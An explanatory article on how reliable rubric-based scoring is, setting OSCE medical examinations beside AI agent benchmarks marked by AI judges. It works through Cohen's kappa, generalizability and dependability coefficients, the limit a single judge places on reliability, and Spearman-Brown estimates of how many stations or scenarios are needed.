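# How reliable are examiner-style rubrics for judging the competence of AI agents?

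## What an examiner-style rubric is, and how its reliability is calculated

An examiner-style rubric is a written list of behaviours that a rater checks for while watching a candidate work or reading a record of what the candidate did. The rater usually marks each item, called a criterion, as met or not met, and the marks either add up to a score or directly determine a pass or fail. Medical schools and licensing bodies have examined people this way for about fifty years, mostly through the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through a series of short set scenarios, called stations.

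Researchers and companies now judge AI agents in much the same way. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps. It includes the model, its tools and the software around them (the harness). The agent receives a scenario and attempts it, and each attempt is called a run. A rater then assesses the results using a rubric. The rater is usually a second AI model, called an AI judge, because a large test can produce tens of thousands of runs.

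Calculation can partly establish how far such marks deserve trust. Specialists in educational testing developed the formulas decades ago for human examinees, and they apply to agents almost unchanged, although the numbers that go into them may be quite different.

### A station and an agent task side by side

For example, at a heart station from the early years of the OSCE, the student had five minutes to examine a patient's pulse and listen for a possible fault in the aortic valve. An examiner watched and marked yes or no on a nine-item checklist, which included whether the student felt the pulse in both arms, timed it with a watch, and sat the patient up to listen. At the next station, the student answered questions about the findings and could not go back to check. Later versions of the checklist added a middle mark for steps attempted but done badly, and a global rating, which is a single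 overall mark that the examiner gives by judgment instead of by adding up criteria.

The agent task comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday errands, each set among the cluttered files of an imaginary user. In the dinner task, a user named Zainab asks for one restaurant for that evening and a short text note that rules out the near-misses and names the exact files that decided the choice on budget and timing. The agent has 180 files to work from. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but an email from the same afternoon reports a private hire there. A Thai restaurant has two branches, and the free table is at the more distant one. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame.

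| | OSCE station | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A patient, a written instruction and five minutes | A two-sentence request and 180 files |
| Candidate | A medical student | A model in a harness |
| Rater | An examiner at the bedside | An AI judge (GPT-6.1 Sol) that opens the files the agent created or changed |
| Criteria | Nine yes/no lines on technique | Nine pass/fail lines, four on correctness and five on safety |
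| Total | Ticks become marks, which join the marks from other stations | None: a single failed criterion fails the task |
| Pass or fail | Usually on the examination as a whole | On each task; the agent's score is the share of runs that pass |

The bottom two rows don't show that an OSCE and ShellBench apply the pass mark at different stages. In an OSCE, candidates can make up for a weak station with marks from other stations, because the marks are added up before the pass mark is applied. ShellBench applies its all-or-nothing rule before adding up marks, so an agent that meets eight of nine criteria earns the same as one that meets none.

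Agent benchmarks use different scoring rules. *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of personal errands on a simulated desktop, weights each criterion and averages the weighted scores over tasks. It also reports a stricter measure, the share of tasks that met every criterion. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if it earns 60% of its points, so a dinner note that met eight of nine criteria would pass. A reader therefore needs to know the rule to interpret a claim that an agent "passed 60% of tasks", and the surest way to find out is to read the rubrics. Some developers publish them. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), for example, released *APEX-Agents*, a set of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, with all its rubrics.

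### Why medicine gave up the long case

For much of the twentieth century, a medical student's clinical examination centred on the "long case", in which examiners assessed the candidate on a single patient (Rangiah, 2026, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*). A few short cases often followed. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* lists the complaints about this format: candidates often did not know clearly what the examiners wanted, assessors could differ because there was no clear marking system, and individual examiners were not always consistent from one year to another. Results also depended on luck, because a student who drew a familiar disease had an advantage over one who drew an obscure disease.

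This luck lowers the reliability of the marks. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* followed 59 candidates and estimated the reliability of a single long case at 0.36 under examination conditions and 0.22 in practice sessions. A reliability of 1 would mean that the spread in marks came entirely from real differences between candidates, and 0 that none of it did. A single short case was less reliable still, at 0.21 in examinations. The OSCE's advantage over the long case must therefore come from having many stations and giving every candidate the same ones, rather than from the quality of any one station.

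Ronald Harden and colleagues described the format in 1975, in what Harden presented as a preliminary report on a "structured examination". According to Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, the present name came a little later, as the title of Gleeson's diploma dissertation at Dundee, and the first examination to carry it took place there in June 1977, when more than 100 final-year students went through 20 surgical stations in one morning. Gleeson is describing Gleeson's own contribution, so a reader may want to discount the division of credit a little, though the dates rest on documents. One examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom" with the checklists.

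### Agreement, reliability and validity

It is easy to run these words together, and a rubric can do well on one of them while failing on another.

Agreement is how often raters give the same mark to the same performance. If two examiners watch a student take a pulse and both tick the line about using a watch, they agree.

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same with other scenarios, raters and runs of the same kind. Suppose the two examiners agree on every line at both stations, but the student does very well at the heart station and struggles with a chest X-ray at the next. The student's result still depends on which station came up, and more examiner training would not fix this lack of reliability.

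Validity is whether a score measures what its users take it to measure. In the dinner task, for example, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the others, 331 attempts, met every criterion except one about naming sources. That criterion requires the note to name five records, and giving the booking's time and party size does not count as naming the booking confirmation. Those 331 attempts received the same fail as a note that recommended a closed bistro.

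The validity of a rubric's score depends on the claim it is used to support. Zainab did ask for the files, so a pass rate of 28.6% seems a fair measure of how often agents carried out her whole request, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of whether they can choose a restaurant. Some of the safety criteria in ShellBench raise a similar problem. Among the tasks marked for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often concerns a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it. Koc and colleagues point out that such criteria partly measure completeness.

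High reliability does not rule out consistent errors. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. An AI judge that consistently scores long replies too high has the same problem. Adding a second judge with the same bias would produce excellent agreement without correcting the error.

### Correcting agreement for chance

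A simple way to measure agreement is to divide the number of marks on which two raters match by the total. But raters can match without paying attention. In ShellBench, agents met individual safety criteria 94% of the time, according to the benchmark's own marking, so a rater who ticked "met" on every line without opening a file would match 94% of those marks.

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the matches that chance alone would supply:

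kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each assigned marks at random but kept their own overall proportions of "met" and "not met". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The inattentive rater above has a kappa of 0 because the observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 94%.

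Koc and colleagues published enough detail to show how the correction works. Human annotators marked a sample of individual criteria without seeing the AI judge's decisions, so 278 of those decisions could be compared with a human label. The kappa for the safety criteria can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Both say met | Only the judge says met | Only people say met | Both say not met | Raw agreement | Kappa |
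|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 186 | 12 | 16 | 64 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Safety criteria only | 81 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 |

Raw agreement is the same in both rows, but for the safety criteria the judge marked 83% as met and the people marked 87%. Two raters guessing at those rates would both say "met" about 72% of the time and both say "not met" about 2% of the time, so they would agree roughly 75% of the time by chance. The most they could exceed chance by is therefore 25.4 percentage points. The judge and the people exceeded it by 15.5, and 15.5 divided by 25.4 is 0.61.

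Even that figure probably overstates reliability in everyday use, because the sample deliberately included more failures than a normal batch of runs, where 94% of safety criteria get a "met". If the judge's two error rates stayed the same in a normal batch, raw agreement would rise to about 94% and kappa would drop to about 0.52. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 17 criteria that the judge had marked as failed, but the pattern is general. As failures become rarer, raw agreement rises but becomes a worse guide to whether the judge can detect them, which is the purpose of a safety rubric.

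Other common measures, such as F1, have a similar weakness. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive marks that were right with the share of true positives it found. It leaves out cases where the judge and the human both say "not met", at least when "met" is the positive mark. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, checked its rubric judge against people on 120 recorded runs and reported an F1 score of 0.949 and a kappa of 0.788.

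Kappa here describes single criteria, while an all-or-nothing verdict on an agent depends on every criterion. A judge that is right 97% of the time on each of nine criteria, with independent errors, would mark all nine correctly in only 76% of runs. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the effect may be smaller, but it does occur. When Koc and colleagues had the judge mark 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six of them received both a pass and a fail.

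### Splitting a score into its sources

Kappa measures agreement between raters who look at the same performance. It doesn't measure how performance varies between scenarios, as it did for the student who was good at hearts and bad at X-rays. Generalizability theory covers both kinds of variation. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard later account. The theory treats the scenarios and raters in a test as a sample from all those the examiners could equally well have used, and estimates how much a score would change with a different sample.

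It begins by writing a single mark as a sum:

mark = average + c + s + r + cs + cr + sr + e

- **c** is the candidate's general standing, above or below the average candidate. This is the part the test is for.
- **s** is the difficulty of the scenario.
- **r** is the severity of the rater, a steady tendency to mark lower (or, with the sign reversed, higher) than other raters.
- **cs** is the candidate-by-scenario interaction: this agent does better or worse on this scenario than its general standing and the scenario's difficulty would predict. A large one is what medical educators mean by case specificity.
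- **cr** is the candidate-by-rater interaction. This rater marks this agent higher or lower than the rater's usual severity would predict.
- **sr** is the scenario-by-rater interaction, as when a rater reads one scenario's criteria unusually strictly.
- **e** is the residual, everything left over, including luck on the day and the three-way interaction of candidate, scenario and rater.

Each of these has a variance, called a variance component and written here as V(c), V(s) and so on. Because the effects are independent, the components add up to the total variance of single marks. To estimate them, testers ideally run a crossed trial, in which every candidate attempts every scenario and every rater marks every attempt. They then use analysis of variance to compare how widely the averages scatter. To estimate V(c) in the simplest case, without raters, they take the mean square for candidates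 (a measure of how far apart the candidates' averages lie), subtract the mean square for the interaction, and divide by the number of scenarios.

When a crossed trial has one attempt and one marking per cell, the residual mixes lasting quirks with luck, and no calculation can tell them apart. *Reliability* and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, both point out that only repeats can separate them.

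Nobody certifies a candidate on one mark, of course. With S scenarios and R raters, averaging shrinks each source of error by the number of times the test samples it. The generalizability coefficient is the share of spread in the final scores that reflects real differences between candidates:

G = V(c) / [ V(c) + V(cs)/S + V(cr)/R + V(e)/(S × R) ]

Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* applies this to a 1989–1990 California science assessment much like an OSCE. Schoolchildren rotated through five practical stations, testing rocks at one and lake water at another, and three raters marked every answer from 0 to 4. The variance components were 0.298 for student, 0.493 for student-by-task, zero for student-by-rater and 0.148 for the residual. With five tasks and three raters, G is 0.73.

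The same components show that agreement between raters can greatly overstate a test's reliability. If two raters mark a whole class on one shared task, their marks will correlate at about (0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148), or 0.84. This correlation counts the student-by-task component (0.493) as ability, because one task can't show how the students would have done on another. If the score is meant to measure ability in science generally, that component counts as error and should appear only in the denominator, so the reliability of one task with one rater is 0.32. Brennan considers this the usual reason why rater correlations overstate the reliability of practical tests. A report on an agent can overstate reliability in the same way if it gives the judge's agreement with people but nothing about other scenarios.

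Making the tasks more alike would shrink the student-by-task component and raise G, but the exam would then measure a narrower range of skills. Brennan calls this the reliability-validity paradox and advises against raising reliability this way.

The formula is also useful for checking published figures. In *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (2016), Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues examined 278 medical students in Mexico City at 18 stations of six minutes each, with one examiner per station. They reported a G of 0.93, which seems to be a calculation error. Their variance components are 17.7 for students and 187.4 for the student-by-station term, which also includes the residual. Dividing 187.4 by 18 stations gives 10.4, and 17.7 / (17.7 + 10.4) is 0.63. A G of 0.93 would require well over 100 stations. The spread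 of the students' final marks is also more consistent with the lower figure. Their standard deviation was 5.7, a variance of about 32, and the student component is only a little over half of that. A G of 0.63 is also within the range of 0.51 to 0.78 that Trejo-Mejía and colleagues quote from earlier examinations of the same kind.

### The stricter coefficient for pass and fail

The formula for G leaves out scenario difficulty and rater severity. If all candidates face the same scenarios and raters, a hard scenario or a severe rater lowers all their scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged, which is good enough for choosing the best of several agents.

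A licence works differently, and so would a certificate for an agent. It compares the candidate with a cut score, the score that separates a pass from a fail, and the cut score stays put when the scenarios happen to be hard. A capable agent can then fail because of the draw. For this use the theory has a second measure, the dependability coefficient, which counts difficulty and severity as error too:

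D = V(c) / [ V(c) + V(cs)/S + V(cr)/R + V(e)/(S × R) + V(s)/S + V(r)/R + V(sr)/(S × R) ]

D can never exceed G, because its denominator includes every term in G's and adds others. In the Californian data, D is only slightly lower (0.70 against 0.73) because the stations were similar in difficulty and the raters similar in severity. Stations and raters may differ more elsewhere. With an AI judge, a change of model could make every mark harsher or more lenient at once, which would move a whole batch of agents across a pass line while barely changing their order on a leaderboard.

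### Why one judge sets a ceiling

Look again at the error terms in G. The candidate-by-scenario term has S underneath it, and the residual has S × R. The candidate-by-rater term has only R. Now set R to 1, as most agent benchmarks in effect do, and let the number of scenarios grow without limit. V(cs)/S goes to zero, and so does V(e)/S. V(cr) stays exactly as it was, which leaves

highest possible G with one rater = V(c) / [ V(c) + V(cr) ]

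This is the single-judge ceiling. It exists because a candidate-by-rater effect is consistent across scenarios. A judge that favors the way one agent writes up its work will favor it in every scenario, so averaging over scenarios can't cancel the effect. Having the same judge mark everything three times won't cancel it either, because repeat marking reduces only the residual. Canceling it requires other judges with different preferences.

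Anand derives the limit for benchmarks with AI judges, credits the algebra to standard theory, and says nobody had measured its consequences for such benchmarks. The ceilings in that study run from 0.60 to 0.93, depending on the test items and on which judges count as eligible. Examiners of people paid the limit less attention, which is perhaps unsurprising, since V(cr) is zero in the Californian data and the ceiling is therefore 1. A single rater would be enough there, and one rater with nine tasks already gives a G of 0.80. Brennan finds small rater components in many practical tests and attributes the Californian result to well-defined rubrics and well-trained raters. He also warns against assuming that rater components will be small, since studies of school marking from 1912 and 1913 found a wide range of grades for the same piece of work. Whether AI judges behave more like the trained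 raters or the schoolteachers needs to be measured for each test.

An invented example shows how the pieces trade off. Let scores run from 0 to 100, and take these components:

- agent: 25, so that agents' true averages differ by a standard deviation of 5 points
- agent-by-scenario: 150
- agent-by-rater: 6
- residual: 100

With one rater and 10 scenarios, the error is 150/10 + 6/1 + 100/10, which is 31. G is 25 / (25 + 31), or 0.45. The same calculation gives the other entries.

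| Scenarios | G with one rater | G with three raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The agent-by-rater component accounts for about 2% of the variance in a single mark, by far the least of the four components, but it sets the upper limit on reliability. A tester who saw only the breakdown of single marks would probably dismiss it.

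With these variance components, it makes sense to add scenarios first, then raters once G begins to level off. With 30 marks, 30 scenarios and one rater give a G of 0.64, while 10 scenarios and three raters give only 0.55, because the agent-by-scenario term far outweighs the others at that size. With 120 marks, 40 scenarios and three raters do better, giving 0.79 compared with 0.76 for 120 scenarios and one rater. The three-rater plan also needs only a third as many agent runs, which may matter more than the marking.

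For a pass/fail certificate, the example needs two more variance components. If scenario difficulty is 100, rater severity is 4 and the scenario-by-rater term is zero, one rater and 40 scenarios give a D of 0.57, compared with a G of 0.67. Rater severity, like the agent-by-rater term, is divided only by the number of raters, so it also lowers the maximum D that adding scenarios can achieve. With one rater, that maximum is 25 / (25 + 6 + 4), or 0.71. Three raters and 100 scenarios give a D of 0.80.

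Treating the judge as fixed removes the ceiling from the calculation. The certificate then covers only how judge A marks this agent, so judge A's tendency to favour particular agents no longer counts as error, and V(cr) joins V(c) in the numerator. G now approaches 1 as scenarios are added. The algebra is legitimate, and Brennan describes the equivalent step for tasks, but advises that treating tasks and raters as samples is almost always preferable. A certificate tied to judge A would in principle lapse when the developer retired that model, and it means less than most people will assume, since they will take "competent" to mean that another qualified judge would have reached the same view.

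A coefficient also depends on which agents are in the trial. V(c) is in the numerator, so a test looks more reliable when the candidates differ widely. The twelve models in ShellBench had average pass rates from 18.8% to 62.5%. Almost any test would rank the best of them above the worst, but the top three were only 1.1 percentage points apart. If V(c) were 5 instead of 25 in a trial of closely matched agents, with every other component unchanged, G for three raters and 100 scenarios would fall from 0.87 to 0.57. The errors in each agent's score would be the same size, which is why Brennan recommends reporting the error variances alongside any coefficient.

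## Clinical examinations: why one case says little about the next, and how many stations are needed

The agent-by-scenario term was the largest source of error in the invented example above. Medical educators have studied its counterpart, case specificity, for almost fifty years because it largely determines how long a clinical examination must be.

### The missing general skill

In the 1960s, designers of medical tests borrowed heavily from personality testing. They treated competence as a set of separate traits, according to *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020). One was problem-solving ability, which they thought they could measure independently of what a student knew. On that view, one patient might be enough to test it, since a good problem solver would do well with any patient.

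In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) looked for a general diagnostic skill by watching experienced physicians work through simulated cases. They compared physicians whom colleagues rated as excellent diagnosticians with the rest. Both groups worked in much the same way, forming a few hypotheses early and then collecting facts to test them. The same physician's performance varied from case to case, and seemed to depend more on knowledge of the disease in question than on any general skill.

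According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the correlation between a candidate's marks on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, the marks on one case account for only 4% of the variance in the marks on another. Question format matters much less than the choice of case. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten note that students' scores on open and multiple-choice questions correlate very highly when the content is the same.

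This was bad news for the long case, because an hour with one patient gives the examiners a close look at a very small sample. The Hot Case, a bedside examination for intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand, still has the problem. Each candidate sees two patients while two examiners watch, and *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia* (2024) puts the reliability of the result at 0.42. Better examiners would not help much, since differences between examiners made up only 3.5% of the variance in scores. (The examiners could confer before settling their marks, which may have made them look more alike than they were.)

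Long cases can be reliable even with real patients, but only if each candidate does many of them. *Standardized or real patients to test clinical competence?* (Wass and colleagues, 2001) studied long cases in which examiners watched candidates take a history from a patient. It projected that ten such 20-minute cases would have a reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the OSCE that the same 214 candidates took.

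### Predicting the effect of more stations

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. Suppose a test has reliability r, and examiners make it k times as long by adding stations of the same kind. Each candidate's true standing now counts k times in the total, so the variance from real differences grows by k². The errors differ from station to station and partly cancel, so their variance grows only by k. This gives

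new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and, solving for the length needed to reach a target R,

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For the Hot Case, r is 0.42 and the target is 0.80, so k is about 5.5 and each candidate would need 11 cases. This matches the study's own figure.

If ten 20-minute cases have a reliability of 0.84, the formula predicts about 0.61 for three, which take an hour. The long case used by the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, which takes 60 minutes with one patient and two examiners, has a reliability of 0.38. The candidates and the marking differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that splitting the hour between three patients makes the result much more reliable.

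The formula is a special case of the one for G and applies when every source of error shrinks as stations are added. That is roughly true of an OSCE, since a new station normally brings a new examiner. When one AI judge marks every scenario, some of the judge's error remains however many scenarios are added. The formula leaves out the limit this places on reliability, so it overstates how much extra scenarios would improve it.

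*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compares several kinds of examination by testing time. Its table appears to contain a few misprints. For example, it gives multiple-choice tests a reliability of 0.93 at both four and eight hours, but the formula gives 0.87 at four. A later version of the table, in the conference presentation *The assessment of Professional Competence* (van der Vleuten, 2018), has 0.87. The figures below come from the later version, except for the last row, which is from 2005.

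| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Simulated patient problems in full | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Long cases | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mini-CEX (short observed encounters with real patients) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

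The rows follow the Spearman-Brown formula almost exactly, so most of these numbers are presumably projections from one estimate per format. Each format's numbers also come from a single study, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using the table to choose the best format. They stress that the OSCE, with its checklists and trained actors, is no more reliable per hour than an oral examination or a series of long cases. They conclude that the OSCE improved on older examinations mainly by sampling more patients and examiners, and that standardization contributed much less. If the same holds for agents, a tester with a fixed budget should probably write more scenarios before refining the criteria of existing ones.

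### Whether the case is the right unit

Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, objected that the case itself might not be the reason performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. They analysed three written examinations of the Medical Council of Canada, which 6,342 graduating students had taken. Each examination had about 35 short cases, each with one or more questions about key decisions, such as which facts to gather or which treatment to give.

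This design let them split the error into two parts. The student-by-case interaction, which is large if students do unexpectedly well or badly on a whole case, had a variance of 0.0195. The interaction between students and single questions within a case had a variance of 0.1106. About 80% of the error lay between questions within a case, so a student who made the right diagnosis might easily choose the wrong treatment for the same patient.

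How to examine students seems to depend on which of the two readings is right. If students are good or bad at whole cases, a second question about the same patient mostly repeats what the first one showed, so the examiner should move on to a new patient. If they are good or bad at individual decisions, the second question is almost as informative as one about a new patient, and it takes less time because the student has already read the case.

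When examination time is fixed, the number of questions per case has little effect on reliability. Norman and colleagues calculated reliability for one to five questions per case and found that it ranged only from 0.541, with one question, to 0.579, with two or three. They recommend two or three questions per case, which still means many cases.

The reason is visible in the error term. With S cases and Q questions per case,

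error = V(student-by-case)/S + V(student-by-question)/(S × Q)

Adding cases reduces both between-case and within-case error, while adding questions to existing cases reduces only within-case error. With the Canadian variances and 70 questions in total, the error variance is 0.0019 for one question on each of 70 cases, 0.0021 for two on each of 35, and 0.0030 for five on each of 14. So spreading the same number of questions over more cases reduces error even if most of it lies within cases, but students then spend more time reading.

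In 2021, five medical schools around Busan, South Korea, cut their OSCE from 12 cases to 8, partly because they lacked the resources for more. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked whether the shorter examination was still reliable enough in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*. The 439 students took the examination over four days, with 12 minutes and about 20 checklist items per case. The reliability coefficient, G, was between 0.69 and 0.71, depending on the day, against a target of 0.70. Park and colleagues called this acceptable for an examination with low to moderate stakes, though they cited a recommendation of at least 0.90 for certification.

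They also concluded that adding items to each case would raise reliability more than adding cases, since differences between items and the residual made up nearly all the variance. But the largest component, at 51% to 58%, was item difficulty, which G excludes. The components that G does include were as follows for the first day.

| Component | Share of variance in single marks | Divided by | Share left in the final score |
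|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.45 | – | 1.45 |
| Student-by-case | 2.60 | 8 cases | 0.33 |
| Residual (student-by-item and luck) | 42.58 | 160 items | 0.27 |

The student-by-case component causes more than half of the error in the final score, even though it is small next to the residual. With these numbers, eight cases could not give a G above 0.82, however many items each case had. Park and colleagues' projections also favour adding cases over adding items. Two hundred items give a G of 0.75 when split into ten cases of 20, but 0.73 when split into eight cases of 25. By the same arithmetic, 20 cases of ten items would give 0.81.

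Park and colleagues estimated that going from eight cases to ten would require another 32 examiners and 8 actors. That expense is a good reason for a medical school to settle for longer checklists, but a weaker one for someone testing agents, who needs no actors and can run a new scenario as often as an old one.

### Why a long checklist gives false comfort

Most OSCE studies report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the parts of a test rise and fall together. With n parts,

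alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total)

Alpha can be calculated across stations, in which case it measures much the same thing as G, or across the items on one station's checklist. Both numbers are called alpha, so if a report gives only "the reliability of the OSCE", the figure could be either one.

Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, collected 188 alpha coefficients from 39 studies. They found separate averages of 0.66 across stations (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.70) and 0.78 across items within a station (0.73 to 0.82). Examinations with more stations, and with more examiners at each station, tended to be more reliable. Brannick and colleagues add that some of these examinations are more reliable than others for reasons nobody fully understands.

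Marks within a station correlate more strongly than marks from different stations because all the items concern the same patient, the same disease and the same few minutes, and usually the same examiner fills them in. A student who saw the disease last week, or whom the examiner likes, scores higher on many items at once. All of this counts as consistency when alpha is calculated. *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a rater who awards the same points regardless of performance can raise alpha.

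Length alone also raises a checklist's alpha, because the Spearman-Brown formula applies to items as well. Thirty items that correlate at only 0.10 with one another have an alpha of 0.77. That may mean the checklist measures this one performance fairly precisely, but it doesn't show how well the candidate would do with the next patient. A 30-criterion rubric for a single agent task could have the same alpha, which would be just as uninformative about the agent's performance on other tasks.

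The gap is clearest for communication skills. Brannick and colleagues found that interpersonal skills had higher reliability than clinical skills within stations but lower reliability across them, although one might expect communication to carry over from patient to patient better than knowledge of diseases. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* reports the same pattern for a 13-item checklist, which was reliable within each station, while marks on the same item varied substantially from case to case. Someone who is good at breaking bad news may be poor at taking a history from a hostile patient. Examiners at different stations may also read the same items differently, since the raters' marks in that study varied a good deal between cases.

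Reliability across stations is the relevant figure for a decision about a student, and 0.66 is low. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth give 0.80 as the usual minimum, with a higher bar for licensing. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a ten-station examination with a reliability of 0.66 would need about 21 stations to reach 0.80 and about 46 to reach 0.90.

### Can five to ten short stations be enough?

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2025) found much more encouraging results in *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*. They pooled 26 alphas from 23 studies and counted 0.80 or more as good. Examinations with 5 to 10 stations of less than ten minutes each had the highest pooled alpha, 0.88. If that held generally, less than two hours of testing would be plenty.

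There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Removing stations from an examination doesn't normally make it more reliable, so if short examinations were more reliable than long ones in a pooled comparison, the schools probably differed in some other way. Perhaps the short examinations covered a narrower range of skills. Alpha would also be high if it were calculated over checklist items instead of stations. The confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.00, is also strange because it lies mostly above the estimate and extends to perfect reliability.

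As a further check, the Spearman-Brown formula shows that marks at any two stations would have to correlate at about 0.42 for ten stations to have an alpha of 0.88, and at about 0.60 for five stations. Correlations between stations usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, ten stations give an alpha of 0.81 and five give 0.68. At 0.2, ten stations give 0.71.

Other evidence on short examinations is less favourable. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, an overview of earlier research, puts reliability at about 0.56 for OSCEs with fewer than ten stations and about 0.74 for those with more. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* (2026) follows a test for nuclear medicine trainees, with five or six stations, over six years. Alpha was 0.66, 0.76, 0.57, 0.28, 0.05 and 0.69, below 0.80 in every year. The stations were easy, with average scores of 86% to 91%, which left little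 room for trainees to differ. In the year when alpha was 0.05, the marks of the two examiners at each station correlated at between 0.46 and 0.87, so the examiners broadly agreed even though the total scores showed almost no consistent differences between trainees.

Ten short stations can reach a reliability of 0.80 when the stations have a lot in common and the candidates differ widely. An examiner can't assume those conditions in advance, and Peng and colleagues' result offers little support for using so few stations when the required reliability is 0.90.

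### What happens when stations disappear

Kumar, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Reliability and Validity Across OSCE Station Numbers in Final MBBS Exam*, tested shorter examinations in a different way, by removing stations from a real one after the fact. They used the 2019 results of 485 final-year students at three campuses of the University of the West Indies, who had each gone through 17 stations. They then drew 2,000 random sets of 6, 8, 10 and 12 stations, keeping the mix of topics balanced, and worked out who would have failed each one. The average failure rates were:

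| Stations | Campus 1 (260 students) | Campus 2 (194 students) | Campus 3 (31 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 6.8% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 5.7% | 9.0% |

On the first campus, the full examination failed 10 students, and a six-station version would have failed about 21 on average, even though the students and their marks at each station were the same. With fewer stations, luck cancels out less, so students' average scores spread further apart. Because the pass mark was well below the typical score, the wider spread put more students below it.

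Kumar and colleagues found that none of these increases was statistically significant, but that isn't very reassuring. For six stations on the first campus, the 95% interval for the change in the failure rate ran from a drop of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 11.5. Depending on which stations were kept, a six-station examination might fail fewer than 3% of the class or more than 15%. The increases were not significant because the results varied so much with the choice of stations, and that variation is what makes a short examination unreliable.

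They also report that scores on six stations correlated at about 0.79 or more with scores on all 17, and take this as a sign that the shorter versions worked well. But the six stations are part of the 17, so the two scores would correlate even if marks on different stations were unrelated. If those marks were also equally spread, the correlation would be √(6/17), or 0.59, for six stations and 0.84 for 12. Alpha is more informative here. It was between 0.32 and 0.61 with six stations, depending on the campus, and between 0.64 and 0.70 with all 17, so even the full examination fell short of 0.80.

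Trejo-Mejía and colleagues projected that increasing the Mexican examination from 18 to 22 stations would raise G from 0.93 to 0.94. With the corrected G of 0.63 for 18 stations, 22 stations would give 0.67, and the examination would need 43 to reach 0.80.

An examination at a pharmacy school in Ohio was somewhat more reliable. Peeters, Cor and colleagues, in *Validation Evidence using Generalizability Theory for an Objective Structured Clinical Examination*, examined 97 students at 14 stations over three weeks and found a G of 0.72. They calculated that 21 stations, seven a week, would raise it above 0.80. The next table compares these examinations. Its last column uses the studies' own projections for the intensive-care and pharmacy examinations, the variance components for the Mexican one, and the Spearman-Brown formula for the other two.

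| Examination | Stations or cases | Reliability | Needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care Hot Case | 2 | 0.42 | 11 |
| Korean medical schools | 8 | about 0.70 | 14 |
| Ohio pharmacy school | 14 | 0.72 | 21 |
| University of the West Indies | 17 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 29 to 38 |
| Mexico City | 18 | 0.63 | 43 |

The counts vary by a factor of four, but the stations also differ in length. Fourteen Korean stations of 12 minutes take just under three hours, 43 Mexican stations of six minutes take a little over four, and the West Indian stations, most of which last seven minutes, also take around four. This fits the four hours in van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's comparison. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* mentions a surgical examination that needed 38 stations and three hours to pass 0.80, and an alternative design with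 eight stations over four hours. Longer stations seem to partly make up for smaller numbers, perhaps because each one calls for more separate decisions, as Norman and colleagues' findings would suggest.

A target of 0.90 multiplies every count in the last column by 2.25, so the Korean schools would need about 31 stations and the Mexican one almost 100. Whether agents need more or fewer scenarios than this depends on how much their performance varies from task to task, which has to be measured separately.

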